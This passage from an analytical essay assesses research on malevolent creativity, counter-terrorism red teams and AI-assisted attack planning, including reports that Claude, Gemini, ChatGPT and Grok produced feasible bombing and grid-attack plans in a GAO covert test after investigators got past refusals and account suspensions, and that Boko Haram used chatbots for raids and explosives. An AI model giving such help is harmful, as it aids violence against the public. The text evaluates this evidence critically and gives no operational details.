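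Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, had set out the evidence against that experiment in *Data Falsificada (Part 3)* (2023). Someone had sorted the data file by whether each person cheated and then by the number of uses listed. All 135 honest participants were in order, but 13 of the 43 cheaters were not. For instance, a cheater credited with 13 uses came between people with four and five. The bloggers believe someone changed these 13 values after sorting the file. When they replaced them with the values the order implied, the cheaters' average fell to about 7, and the difference between cheaters and honest participants was no longer significant. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, none of Gino's co-authors had helped collect the data. Gino has denied falsifying data.

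A different 2012 paper on dishonesty, by Gino, Ariely and others, was also retracted over concerns about fabricated data, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. Neither retraction concerns *The Dark Side of Creativity* or proves anything about its data, but both are a good reason to give more weight to tests by other researchers.

The best test of whether creative thinking makes people more dishonest is a preregistered experiment in *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty* (Reis, Pfister and colleagues, 2023). It split 450 participants into three equal groups. One group thought of uses for a pen and a bottle, another looked for a word that linked three others, and the third sorted labels by a fixed rule. Before and after this task, participants thought of a number from 1 to 8, saw a number on the screen and earned 50 pence if they said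 the two matched.

If all participants were honest, about 12.5 per cent would report a match. The regression estimates imply that about 27 per cent reported one before the task and about 48 per cent afterwards. If everyone with a real match reported it, about a sixth of the people without one lied the first time and about two-fifths the second time. But lying rose by a similar amount in all three groups, so creative thinking made no detectable difference.

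Reis and colleagues used different tasks from the earlier experiments, and they suggest that hard mental work during the creative tasks might have made people more honest and hidden an effect. But their groups were three to four times as large as those in some of the earlier experiments, and small groups are more likely to produce a false result by chance.

Studies of the link between creative personality and unethical behaviour have had mixed results. *The Gray Side of Creativity* (Mai, Ellis and Welsh, 2015) tested the link in three studies and, according to Reis and colleagues, found it only when something had first put participants in a creative state. *Are Creative People More Unethical?* (Zettler, 2021) describes two studies of about 1,000 people each. In the first, creative people were better at inventing excuses for bad behaviour and, to the same degree, at finding reasons for good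 behaviour. In the second, people who considered themselves creative cheated slightly more on one task, while people who did well on creativity tests cheated slightly less.

According to PsyPost, Storme, Celik and Myszkowski found in a meta-analysis of 36 studies that more creative people tended to be more unethical, regardless of how creativity was measured. But pooling studies does not remove their flaws, and other meta-analysts disagree about the direction of the link.

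Even a firm link between creativity and dishonesty would matter little for terrorism or serious fraud. Gino and Ariely examined whether participants would cheat for a few dollars, not whether they cheated in creative ways. Being better at justifying petty cheating would make little difference to someone who has already decided to rob a bank.

### From an idea to a wish to act

Most experiments stop once participants have written down their ideas. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* argues that this omits the decisive step from idea to action, and notes that revenge fantasies are common but actual revenge is much rarer. In its study, 160 people thought up acts of revenge and then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to carry them out in various circumstances. They gave the highest rating (4.11) when the wrongdoer had hurt their friends or family,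 and one of the lowest (2.54) when the wrongdoer was a distant person.

The more inventive participants were slightly more likely than others to say they would take revenge if the target was distant or if they would suffer no consequences. More aggressive people were more likely to say they would do so out of anger or hurt pride. The correlations were weak, between about 0.15 and 0.25, and participants only predicted their own behavior. But if the pattern holds, making harm look riskier might discourage inventive people more than angry ones.

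### A prank on a rival team

The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) at the University of Nebraska at Omaha has studied how AI changes the harmful ideas people have. The US Department of Homeland Security funds this work. For *AI Made Me Do It?*, Theobald, d'Amato and colleagues recruited 180 people online, told them that a fictional opposing team posed a social threat, and asked them to invent a prank against it. Participants first had five minutes to gather information, during which 64 used a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT, 47 typed questions to an avatar that answered aloud, and 69 had only a digital notebook.

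The researchers expected AI to make the pranks more original, better and more harmful, but the notebook group's ideas were more harmful than those of either AI group. As predicted, using an AI tool to gather information was associated with more original ideas. Other results were harder to interpret. People who got their information from the chatbot had worse ideas than those who got it from the avatar, and people who used the chatbot to evaluate their ideas ended up with more harmful ones.

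Theobald and colleagues conclude that publicly available AI "prevented harmful ideation", but they found only that the AI groups' ideas were less harmful. The tools may have discouraged nasty suggestions. Alternatively, the AI groups may have had less time to think, because they spent part of their five minutes typing questions and reading or listening to answers, while the notebook group spent all five thinking about their rivals. A fourth group with an ordinary search engine would have helped to separate these explanations. It would also have given a more realistic measure of uplift, because an attacker without a chatbot can still use the internet.

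The finding about evaluation is even weaker. The researchers assigned people to a tool but apparently let them choose how to use it, and people who already had a vicious prank in mind may have been keener to have the chatbot evaluate it. The same doubt applies to the finding that gathering information with AI made ideas more original.

The researchers call their results significant but give no averages or effect sizes. By a standard calculation, an experiment with groups of 64 and 69 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and would often miss a smaller one. The researchers also compared several ratings across several uses of AI, which makes it more likely that at least one difference arose by chance. The experiment took place before the November 2024 presidential election, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

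### Constrained, unconstrained and agentic AI

The same team has also argued that AI could increase harm. *Harnessing Harm* (d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues, 2025) reviews how AI might help people at every stage, from defining a problem to planning how to carry out an idea. The argument is theoretical, and the prank experiment does not refute it, because an AI tool may refuse to help with harm even when it is able to.

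Hunter and Elson (2025), in *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, compared constrained and unconstrained AI tools to see how much refusal matters. Participants again responded to a social threat, and the constrained tool suppressed harmful ideas. This result makes it more likely that the tools' limits, and not just the time spent typing, explain the milder pranks in the earlier experiment. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect.

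Hunter and Elson infer that safeguards "can prevent attacks from being planned", which goes well beyond what the experiment showed. The researchers assigned each participant a tool, but an attacker can choose one, and some freely available models refuse nothing. The result is therefore better evidence about people who use whatever chatbot is at hand than about people who look for one that will help them.

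NCITE has since planned a better-designed comparison that adds a neutral task. According to NCITE's *How can terrorists use AI, the metaverse, and video games*, participants will do either a harmful or a neutral task with either a censored or an uncensored model. If the censored model also leads to duller ideas on the neutral task, it may simply be a worse model, and its effect on harmful ideas would be weak evidence about its safeguards. But the design has no group without AI, so it can't measure the uplift from either model, only the difference between them.

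An agentic AI system can plan and act on its own, not just answer questions. In *Examining Agentic AI-Human Collaboration in Malevolent Creativity*, d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues (2026) studied people who gave harmful planning tasks to such a system, which then began to go against or beyond their intentions. People's trust in the system and their desire to carry out its plans depended heavily on whether it had behaved as they expected. Their desire to act varied more with what the system produced, while their trust depended more on their existing attitudes.

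This experiment at least covers carrying out a plan, which most others do not. One speculative reading is that unpredictable AI systems deter some people who might misuse them, so making systems more reliable could remove a small obstacle to misuse. The abstract again gives no sample size or effect size, and participants in an experiment risk nothing by saying they want to act on a plan.

NCITE's *Malevolent Creativity* (2025), a plan for experiments on agentic AI and robots, predicts that access to such systems will make harmful ideas more common and more novel when people identify strongly with a group and feel justified. The abstract of the 2026 report gives no result for that prediction. The prediction about pranks failed, so it would be unwise to assume this one is right.

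### How much can pranks show about terrorists?

Paid volunteers who invent pranks on an imaginary team may intend only to finish the task, so strictly speaking these experiments measure how well people can imitate malevolent creativity. The raters also compare only minor harms, and what makes a prank more harmful may not make a bombing deadlier.

It is unclear in which direction the results would mislead. A chatbot's refusal may easily deter someone who hardly cared about the prank, but not a terrorist, in which case the experiments exaggerate the value of safeguards. They may also underestimate how much AI could help a determined person, who would use it for months instead of five minutes. But a lack of ideas may not be the main obstacle. The September 11 plan waited years for a sponsor, money and pilots.

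The experiments are more informative about harm that ordinary people do, such as bullying a colleague or harassing someone online, because the participants resemble the people who do these things, the provocation is realistic, and the acts may take only a few minutes to plan. The experiments also show that a claim about AI and harmful ideas can be tested and found wrong, as the prediction about pranks was.

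The biggest gap in these experiments is that raters judge how original and harmful a prank is, but nobody tries to stop it. Researchers could add a defender without making the task any more dangerous. Half the volunteers could plan pranks in a game while the other half tried to prevent them over several rounds. Only some defenders would learn what had happened in earlier rounds. This would test whether AI helps one side more than the other, and whether novelty decays as quickly as the functional model implies.

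## How security analysts try to anticipate new methods, and how well it works

Security agencies want to find harmful ideas before attackers do, whereas psychologists ask volunteers for such ideas in order to study them. Much of the agencies' work dates from the inquiry into the September 11 attacks. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, chapter 11 of the 9/11 Commission's report, found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management in the US government. The failure of imagination became the most famous, and American and French officials later recruited analysts, novelists and illustrators to supply the imagination that was supposedly missing.

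### Imagined and set aside

The Commission itself wrote that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1999 intelligence staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration listed it among the ways Osama bin Laden might strike. They judged it unlikely because it would give him no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Planners at NORAD, which defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped the idea as unrealistic and as a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, worried about aircraft, but he told the Commission that his concern came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence agencies' warnings.

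The Commission therefore wanted more than an expert with a good idea. It called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", and it found a model in the methods that American intelligence had developed after Pearl Harbor, mainly for use against the Soviet Union. These methods have four steps:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Work out which signs would come before the most dangerous kinds of attack.
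3. Collect intelligence on those signs where possible.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange for an earlier warning.

The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not taken these steps for attacks with aircraft. In the Commission's view, a red team would soon have noticed that the attackers' main difficulty was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Flying lessons for suspected extremists would then have been a sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI report from Arizona raised this concern, and in August officials arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. Senior CIA officials learned of the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The news had no effect on their warnings, because nobody had identified flight training as a sign of this kind of attack.

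The reasoning is good, but the Commission already knew which plot to look for. A red team in 1999 would have studied many kinds of attack, each with its own list of signs. Clarke testified that there were at least tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, so one more about suicide hijacking would have been hard to spot. *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* (Schneier, 2009) rejects the diagnosis of a failure of imagination and blames poor coordination in the FBI and the attackers' luck. The disagreement is partly about what "imagination" means, because officials had thought of the method but did not take it seriously enough to prepare for it.

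### Red cells

George Tenet, the CIA's director, created a unit called the Red Cell within two days of the September 11 attacks. In *Red Team*, a public discussion of his book at the Council on Foreign Relations, Micah Zenko said that Tenet wanted papers so different from ordinary analysis that they would shock and annoy senior officials. Tenet chose six or seven members, none of them an expert on terrorism, because the people who know a subject best may be the least likely to see it differently. The Red Cell labelled its papers so that nobody would mistake them for the agency's official view. According to Clement, in *The Early Years of Intel Integration*, the unit later covered most regions and subjects, and it was still operating in 2021.

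WORLD's *Red Cell insider*, an interview with former Red Cell analyst Mark Henshaw, shows why Tenet wanted people who were free to sound foolish. Henshaw said colleagues would probably have laughed at an analyst who described the September 11 plot the day before it happened, and would have treated that analyst as a prophet two days later.

A permanent unit of this kind becomes less novel over time. Zenko said readers come to expect the Red Cell to think differently and get used to it. The CIA has tried to keep its papers useful by timing them to the president's schedule, since a clever paper will go unread if nobody in the White House is worried about the problem it covers.

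The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up a similar office, the Analytic Red Cell, but brought in more outsiders. *Homeland Security Employs Imagination* (2009), a blogger's summary of a 2004 Washington Post article, mentions futurists, philosophers, software programmers, a pop musician and a thriller writer. The thriller writer Brad Thor also took part, and Roll Call's *How Creative Thinking Could Help Prevent the Next 9/11* (2016) quotes him as praising it as far more forward-thinking than anything else he had seen the government do. His praise is weak evidence that the sessions made anyone safer.

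### Film-makers and science fiction writers

Accounts of Hollywood's role differ. TheWrap's *Inside the Pentagon’s Secret Post-9/11 Summit With Hollywood A-Listers* describes an evening in October 2001 when directors including Oliver Stone and David Fincher met army officers in California to imagine new disasters. ABC News' *Government Consults Brains Behind Die Hard, MacGyver*, published that month, reported a video conference between film-makers and the Pentagon about simulation technology for training soldiers. A spokeswoman for the university institute involved, which had worked with the army since 1999, said the meeting was not a reaction to the attacks. The two articles may describe different meetings, but if they describe the same one, the account published at the time is less dramatic.

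Science fiction writers had a longer-lasting role. ASIS International's *The Future of Threat Predictions* (2008) describes SIGMA, a group of authors who advised DHS, the Defense Department, the White House and NASA. Its founder, the writer Arlan Andrews, at first recruited only authors with doctorates so that officials would take them seriously. By 2008 the group had dropped that requirement and had 35 members.

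France went furthest when its armed forces ministry launched the Red Team Défense in 2019, in which science fiction authors, scriptwriters and illustrators imagined threats to France between 2030 and 2060. In *La Red Team Défense*, Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022) explain that the ministry looked so far ahead because a missile submarine takes more than twenty years to develop and then patrols for about thirty. One that designers began planning in 2022 will therefore have to cope with the conflicts of the 2070s. They also mention a historical study that found most of the US Army's forecasts since 1945 had been wrong. They see the scenarios as a way to widen the range of possibilities that officers consider, not as forecasts with probabilities.

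*Imagining Beyond the Imaginary* (Fayet and Férey, 2023) describes how the project worked. The writers formed the "Red Team" and ministry staff formed the "Blue Team". A "Purple Team" of academics, a "White Team" of scientific advisers and a "Black Team" of coordinators supported them. The budget was more than €2 million. The writers had no military experience, so specialists briefed them on science, politics and the armed forces. Roussié and colleagues say the briefings were necessary because officers who find a scenario implausible will argue only about its plausibility.

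The first published scenario, "P-Nation", begins with environmental disasters in the 2030s that drive millions from their homes. Governments respond by implanting chips in their citizens, and people who refuse the chips join the refugees at sea. Their floating slums grow into the first nation without territory, which survives by piracy and coastal raids. French forces would face an enemy that has a population and grievances but no land to occupy. Creativity researchers would call this recombination, since refugees, pirates and electronic surveillance are all familiar and only the political unit they form is new.

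### How the methods work

Most of these groups used some form of brainstorming, which the American advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised in his 1953 book *Applied Imagination*. It is the clearest example of a method that threat analysis has borrowed from the study of creativity. *Smart, Savvy, Insightful* (Nowick, 2012), by a former head of the DHS red cell, divides brainstorming into stages. The group first defines the problem. Each member then writes down as many ideas as possible, alone and in silence, and the group sorts these into categories, picks the categories worth pursuing and decides what to do next. The procedure moves from divergent thinking to convergent thinking, which narrows the answers down.

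In experiments published in 1987, the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found that people who worked alone and then pooled their ideas produced more of them than the same number of people talking together, mainly because only one person in a group can speak at a time. Under the rules in the US Army's handbook on red teams, which Fayet and Férey summarise, members write down their thoughts before discussing them, give some feedback anonymously and take turns to speak. Army officers may also hesitate to contradict a superior whose opinion their promotion depends on.

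A red team adds a role to this procedure. Its members study what the adversary wants and can do, choose the adversary's most likely or most dangerous courses of action, and may then recommend defences. Nowick says that a red team should include people who know the adversary well, whereas Tenet deliberately left them out. The difference makes sense if Tenet's team was meant to question its own agency's assumptions, which benefits from people new to the subject, while Nowick has in mind a team that imitates an enemy and so needs to know something about it.

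The criminologist Paul Ekblom similarly advises people who design products and buildings to "think thief", which means imagining, before anything goes into production, how someone might steal, damage or misuse it. For example, the designer of a café chair would ask where customers put their bags and what a thief would see. The method suits crime prevention because designers face a few common offences that many people commit, whereas a counter-terrorism analyst has to imagine a rare event with few precedents.

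After a red team lists possible attacks, the defender still needs what Cropley would call competing solutions. The functional model's order of criteria is also useful for judging the list, since it implies that the team should discard attacks that would fail before considering how surprising the others are. Brainstorming can encourage the opposite order, because participants enjoy the strangest ideas most.

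### One exercise, from brief to report

In 2004 DHS asked its red cell to speculate about how terrorists might exploit a major hurricane. About 35 experts met at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and produced a four-page report for officials only. The Washington Post blogger William Arkin obtained and published the report, and Farber (2005), in *DHS Report*, circulated Arkin's sarcastic post about it.

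According to other accounts, about 20 people usually met for a day and split into small groups, each with its own question. In The New Republic's *Novel Approach*, the novelist Brad Meltzer recalled a 2004 session with a chemist, a psychologist, a Secret Service officer and some intelligence staff. The organisers gave his group a target and asked how they would attack it. Meltzer proposed the craziest idea he could think of, and the specialists told him what would not work and where the real weaknesses were. Much as creativity researchers recommend, one person generated ideas and others evaluated them, but the group apparently did both at once rather than in separate stages.

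The hurricane report concluded that terrorists were unlikely to exploit a hurricane. It added that a group like al-Qaeda might conceivably time an attack to coincide with one if it already had that attack planned elsewhere in the region or country. Arkin called the analysis inane and asked why it took experts to reach such a conclusion.

That is a little unfair, because advising police not to worry about something can save them time and money, and a red cell that found every threat alarming would be less useful. But the report was almost impossible to prove wrong, since its main finding allowed for an exception and its warning was only that something was conceivable. Hurricane Katrina struck a year later without a terrorist attack, which fitted the report's conclusion, but people who had never thought about the question would also have expected no attack.

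### What is known about results

Some red teams produce clear results because they attack a real system. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, hackers working for the U.S. National Security Agency broke into the Defense Department's networks within four days. Fayet and Férey say the exercise helped bring about a presidential directive the next year that treated cyberattacks as a potential threat.

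Finding a weakness does not ensure that anyone will fix it. From 1995 the FAA had a red team of six to seven people who repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. They reported what they found, but Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations that the agency did little to make the airline industry improve. Nowick gives an older example from 1932, when the US Navy successfully simulated a surprise Japanese air attack on Pearl Harbor but did not heed its own findings.

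Teams that only imagine attacks are much harder to assess. *The French army's Red Team program* describes the scenarios as "dysperformative", meaning that their writers want to provoke a reaction that prevents the scenarios from coming true. The evidence for the French project therefore consists mainly of opinions. One ministry staff member told Fayet and Férey that it had "opened the chakras" of senior officers. Others complained that the period from 2030 to 2060 was too distant and that the published scenarios avoided naming any real adversary. Roussié and colleagues cite the ministry's new energy strategy as evidence that the "P-Nation" scenario was relevant, but the ministry had presented that strategy before the scenario appeared, so the scenario cannot have led to it.

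Experiments have tested parts of the method. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked people to imagine themselves as the parties to nine real but disguised conflicts and predict what those parties decided. Students with relevant experience were right 31 per cent of the time and novices 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. When groups of novices acted out the conflicts against each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time. Participants chose from a short list of possible decisions, so the study does not show whether role-play helps people foresee a new method. But it suggests that imagining an enemy's thoughts is less useful than playing the enemy against an opponent who responds. This fits the theory that attackers and defenders shape each other's choices.

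Other tests concern structured analytic techniques, which is what intelligence agencies call set procedures such as brainstorming and devil's advocacy. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list several explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Analysts who had just learned the technique gave slightly less accurate probabilities than colleagues who had not. Statistically correcting several analysts' estimates and then averaging them improved accuracy substantially. The technique is meant for judging explanations, so its failure is weak evidence about procedures for generating ideas.

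A RAND study by Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce (2016) was more favourable. They found that intelligence papers based on structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than other papers. They also reported that the American agencies had made little effort to evaluate the techniques systematically. Brainstorming is meant to widen the range of outcomes, but a paper that covers more of them is not necessarily more accurate, since one that listed every possibility would always include the right one.

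A fairer test would give red teams old intelligence files that end before a real change in method, with details disguised so that nobody recognises the case. Judges would count how often the teams ranked the actual method near the top, compared with ordinary analysts who spent the same amount of time. The test should also include files from cases in which nothing new happened, to show how often each group raised a false alarm.

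### Asking an AI system for threats

Researchers at NCITE, which ran the prank experiments, have proposed adding AI to these methods. d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues (2025) argue in *Opportunities for using generative AI for malevolent creativity information gathering* that defenders should work through the same creative process as attackers, with the same tools. Their guide advises security staff on how to use generative AI in a controlled and ethical way to simulate harmful uses, so that they can identify threats sooner.

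The idea is sensible, since an AI system can list many possibilities in minutes, while some DHS exercises took weeks to arrange. But the guide only offers advice, and its abstract cites no trial in which security staff foresaw more with AI than without it. NCITE's own experiments give the idea mixed support, and an analyst who relied on a constrained system might be falsely reassured by a list that left out the more dangerous possibilities.

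AI also speeds up thinking of possible attacks, which was already the easiest step. The FAA and NORAD had each thought of a suicide hijacking without it. AI systems tested on tax avoidance were worse at judging schemes than at inventing them, and if that holds for threats, analysts will have more bad ideas to discard. It may be more useful to have AI systems play attacker and defender against each other, since interaction helped so much in Green and Armstrong's study.

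### Too many plots

Schneier objects to hiring novelists because they produce "movie-plot threats", which are specific, vivid and very unlikely. People tend to judge how probable something is by how easily they can picture it, and professional writers are good at helping them picture things. A group that continues past the obvious threats will reach its most far-fetched ideas last, so those will be freshest in everyone's mind. If writers come up with 137 threats, officials may also conclude that the danger is greater than they had thought, even if they realise that the number is absurd.

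Schneier bases part of this argument on experiments by Magne Jørgensen in which software engineers who did more risk analysis became more optimistic about their projects. Schneier thinks the same mental habits would make people more fearful of terrorism because they feel less in control of it. This inference is plausible, but the experiments found the opposite effect and were in a different field.

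The objection about money does not depend on the psychology. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "DHS"*, a blog archive, complains that airports banned small sharp objects after hijackers used them, and made passengers take off their shoes after a man hid a bomb in his. To see the problem with defending against one plot at a time, suppose terrorists could choose among 1,000 equally likely and equally harmful plots. A measure that completely blocks ten of them removes 1 per cent of the expected harm, and less if the attackers switch to another plot. A measure that reduces the harm from every plot by 5 per cent, such as better emergency care, prevents at least five times as much harm.

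Defenders of red teams can reply that officials do not have to protect against every plot a team imagines. Nowick's procedure includes a stage for discarding ideas, and a team can look for a weakness that many plots share. Schneier accepts that scenarios can lead to new insights but objects to relying on them too much. The reply works only if officials discard the vivid ideas, and the airport rules suggest they find this hard. An official will face an inquiry for ignoring a plot that later succeeds, but probably not for wasting money on one that never happens.

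The New Republic reports a related criticism from terrorism specialists. Marc Sageman, who studied al-Qaeda's networks, turned down invitations to join red teams because he thought the participants had overactive imaginations. The political scientist Fawaz Gerges interviewed convicted terrorists and found them surprisingly amateurish. A man who played a leading part in the assassination of the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat told him it was a miracle that the plan had worked. Specialists may therefore invent plots cleverer than those of real terrorists. Steve Simon, a former White House official, compared the exercises to ink-blot tests, in which people see their own fears.

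These criticisms are strongest where analysts know least about the enemy, which is also where they most want to use imagination. Knowing the enemy does not guarantee useful results, however. Zenko said that the US military command for the Middle East had staff who imitated Islamic State, but that commanders did not find the work very practical and could have read much the same in The Economist.

### Giving attackers ideas

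Terrorists may read published scenarios that were written to help stop them. AP's *Security Report Outlines Terror Scenarios* (2005) describes how several American states accidentally posted a confidential DHS document on their public websites. The document described a dozen ways terrorists might attack, so that local officials could prepare.

There is some evidence that attackers get ideas from publicly expressed fears. In a 1999 memo, which the journalist Alan Cullison later found on an al-Qaeda computer in Kabul, bin Laden's deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. Al-Qaeda then spent time and money on a programme that achieved very little, apparently because the group lacked the skill to carry out the idea.

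A broad scenario usually helps attackers less than defenders, because most groups are limited by money, skill or people. A scenario that describes a particular weakness and how to exploit it is an exception, which is a good reason to keep such details secret. The French ministry has kept some of its scenarios classified. "P-Nation" is safe to publish because nobody can use it to plan an attack, but for the same reason it gives officers little to act on soon.

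In *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*, Sangar (2025) argues that published scenarios also encourage the public to accept a larger political role for the armed forces. In one French scenario, citizens withdraw into separate digital worlds, civilian institutions prove powerless and the army restores unity. The book of the first season's scenarios became a bestseller. The argument is about what the stories imply, and Sangar does not measure whether readers changed their minds. Still, a ministry that pays for stories about future dangers has an interest in which institution they show resolving the crisis.

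### A plan that Israel already had

On October 7, 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the New York Times that November that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan, a document of about 40 pages, more than a year earlier. Hamas followed the plan closely, but Israeli military and intelligence officials had judged it aspirational, beyond what Hamas could do.

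In July 2023 an analyst in Israeli signals intelligence warned that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise that resembled Hamas's attack plan. A colonel praised the analysis but dismissed the scenario as "totally imaginative". Israel had the enemy's own plan, which was at least as good as any scenario a red team could have supplied, and the analyst had noticed one of the signs that should come before such an attack. The failure came from senior officers' beliefs about what Hamas was able to do. The FAA's analysts had made a similar mistake in 1999 by relying on a theory of what hijackers wanted.

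Hindsight makes the officers' judgment look worse than it may have been, because armies and armed groups write many plans that they never carry out. Suppose that Israeli analysts had put the chance of such an attack within a year at 1 in 100. Suppose also that Hamas would certainly have rehearsed in some way, that 90 per cent of real plans would lead to a rehearsal like the one in July, and that 20 per cent of idle ones would too. These figures are invented. After seeing the rehearsal, the analysts should have raised their estimate to about 4 per cent:

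(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.043

An officer would still have been right to call the attack unlikely, but a 4 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale justifies keeping more soldiers near the border. Officials can go wrong by ignoring a threat because it is unlikely.

Devil's advocates are supposed to prevent this kind of mistake. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small department to argue against the prevailing view. The department still existed fifty years later but did not prevent the second surprise. William Colby, the CIA's director in 1973, also proposed a formal way to challenge analysts' assumptions. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* reports that his proposal came to nothing, though it influenced later efforts such as the Red Cell.

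Nowick's method of indicators addresses the problem more directly. Analysts who disagree about whether an attack will happen start by agreeing on the steps that would have to precede it, then watch for those steps. The method can change a decision only if senior officers also agree beforehand how they will respond to each step, such as by sending reinforcements after a rehearsal. Otherwise they can explain away each new sign with the same theory that led them to dismiss the plan.

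## Harmful plans made with AI in covert tests and in the field

After 2001 the Department of Homeland Security paid novelists and specialists to think up terrorist attacks. In April 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, asked the four most widely used AI chatbots to do the same kind of work, to test whether they would help someone who meant to carry out the attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all helped.

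### The GAO's covert test

The investigators used two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned each chatbot to one scenario, ran each test once and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. Every chatbot produced a detailed plan in less than 12 hours. The prompts triggered safeguards in every case, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators bypassed them. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, and judged them feasible.

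According to the GAO, the information in the plans "wasn't new". The chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. These plans are routine products on the functional model's scale. The investigators checked whether the plans were feasible, not whether they were original, so the test doesn't show that a chatbot is unable to invent a method.

Faster planning can still help an attacker. It gives the police less time to discover the plot, and it lets the attacker respond sooner when a defender adapts. The benefit depends on how long the rest of the plot takes. If a plot takes 26 weeks, including six weeks of research, cutting the research to a day shortens the plot by less than a quarter. Faster research would have done little to speed up the September 11 plot, because the plotters were waiting for money and pilots.

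The "weeks or months" figure is also hard to assess. The GAO did not have a second group of investigators write the same plans with a search engine, so the test has no measured time to compare with the 12 hours and cannot show uplift. The plans did not have to succeed against a defender either. The investigators could keep trying after a chatbot suspended their accounts, while a real plotter would have to worry that the company might call the police.

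Four successes in four attempts are too few to establish the success rate precisely. If each attempt had a 40 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed about 2.6 per cent of the time (0.4⁴), so the result doesn't rule out a rate only a little above 40 per cent. But even a low rate would offer little protection if an attacker can try again. All four companies told the GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

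In a larger test, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses to 27 models, without following up when a model refused. According to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body, about a third of the responses would have given an attacker usable help, and open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request. This test gives a better idea than the GAO's of how often a single request works, but the GAO's is better evidence about someone who persists. Tech Against Terrorism calls the help "uplift", but it too made no comparison with people who used only the internet.

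Both tests are relevant to a weakness in the laboratory studies of harmful ideas. In those studies, constrained chatbots seemed to suppress vicious pranks, but the volunteers had no strong reason to persist. The GAO's investigators persisted, and the safeguards did not stop them.

### Boko Haram's AI units

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study of how an active terrorist organisation had used AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews in north-east Nigeria with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. The interviewees came from both Boko Haram factions, one of which is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026),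 Juelich says that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and that people talked to her only after she had built a great deal of trust.

The former members described chatbots mainly as problem-solvers. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the factions used them at every stage of a mission, from preparation to review. Fighters asked about planning raids, using captured weapons and making explosives more powerful. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, both factions set up specialised AI units, and Islamic State reportedly trained Boko Haram commanders to use the systems.

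That arrangement resembles how Islamic State spread its drone methods and fits Dass's emphasis on knowledge transfer between groups.

*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes a former fighter on the appeal of chatbots: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Terrorist groups have good reason to want accuracy, as PIRA's early mortars and Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme showed. Members of a secret group can describe a fault to a chatbot and get an answer without recruiting an expert. If the answers are good, this removes one of the disadvantages clandestine groups have had compared with firms.

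It is much less clear that the chatbots gave Boko Haram methods that were new to anyone outside the group. In Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, a former ISWAP member says the group learned from AI-assisted analysis to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle instead of large numbers of fighters. The change was new to ISWAP and may have been very useful, but armies have long known the advantages of small units. ISWAP's earlier attacks had also gone badly, and its commanders might have drawn the same lesson from their losses.

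The interviews rely on memories that may be inaccurate. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, so they were recalling events at least several months old, and often older. Former members may also exaggerate their group's sophistication, or credit a chatbot with a success that had several causes. Members who stayed might give a different account.

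On the other hand, Juelich interviewed 27 people from two rival factions, many of them more than once, which is stronger evidence than the account of one defector, who might exaggerate. As technical specialists, they would also know better than ordinary fighters what a chatbot had been used for. The study probably understates what a similar group could get from AI today, because they were describing the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than those of late 2026.

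### The motorcycles

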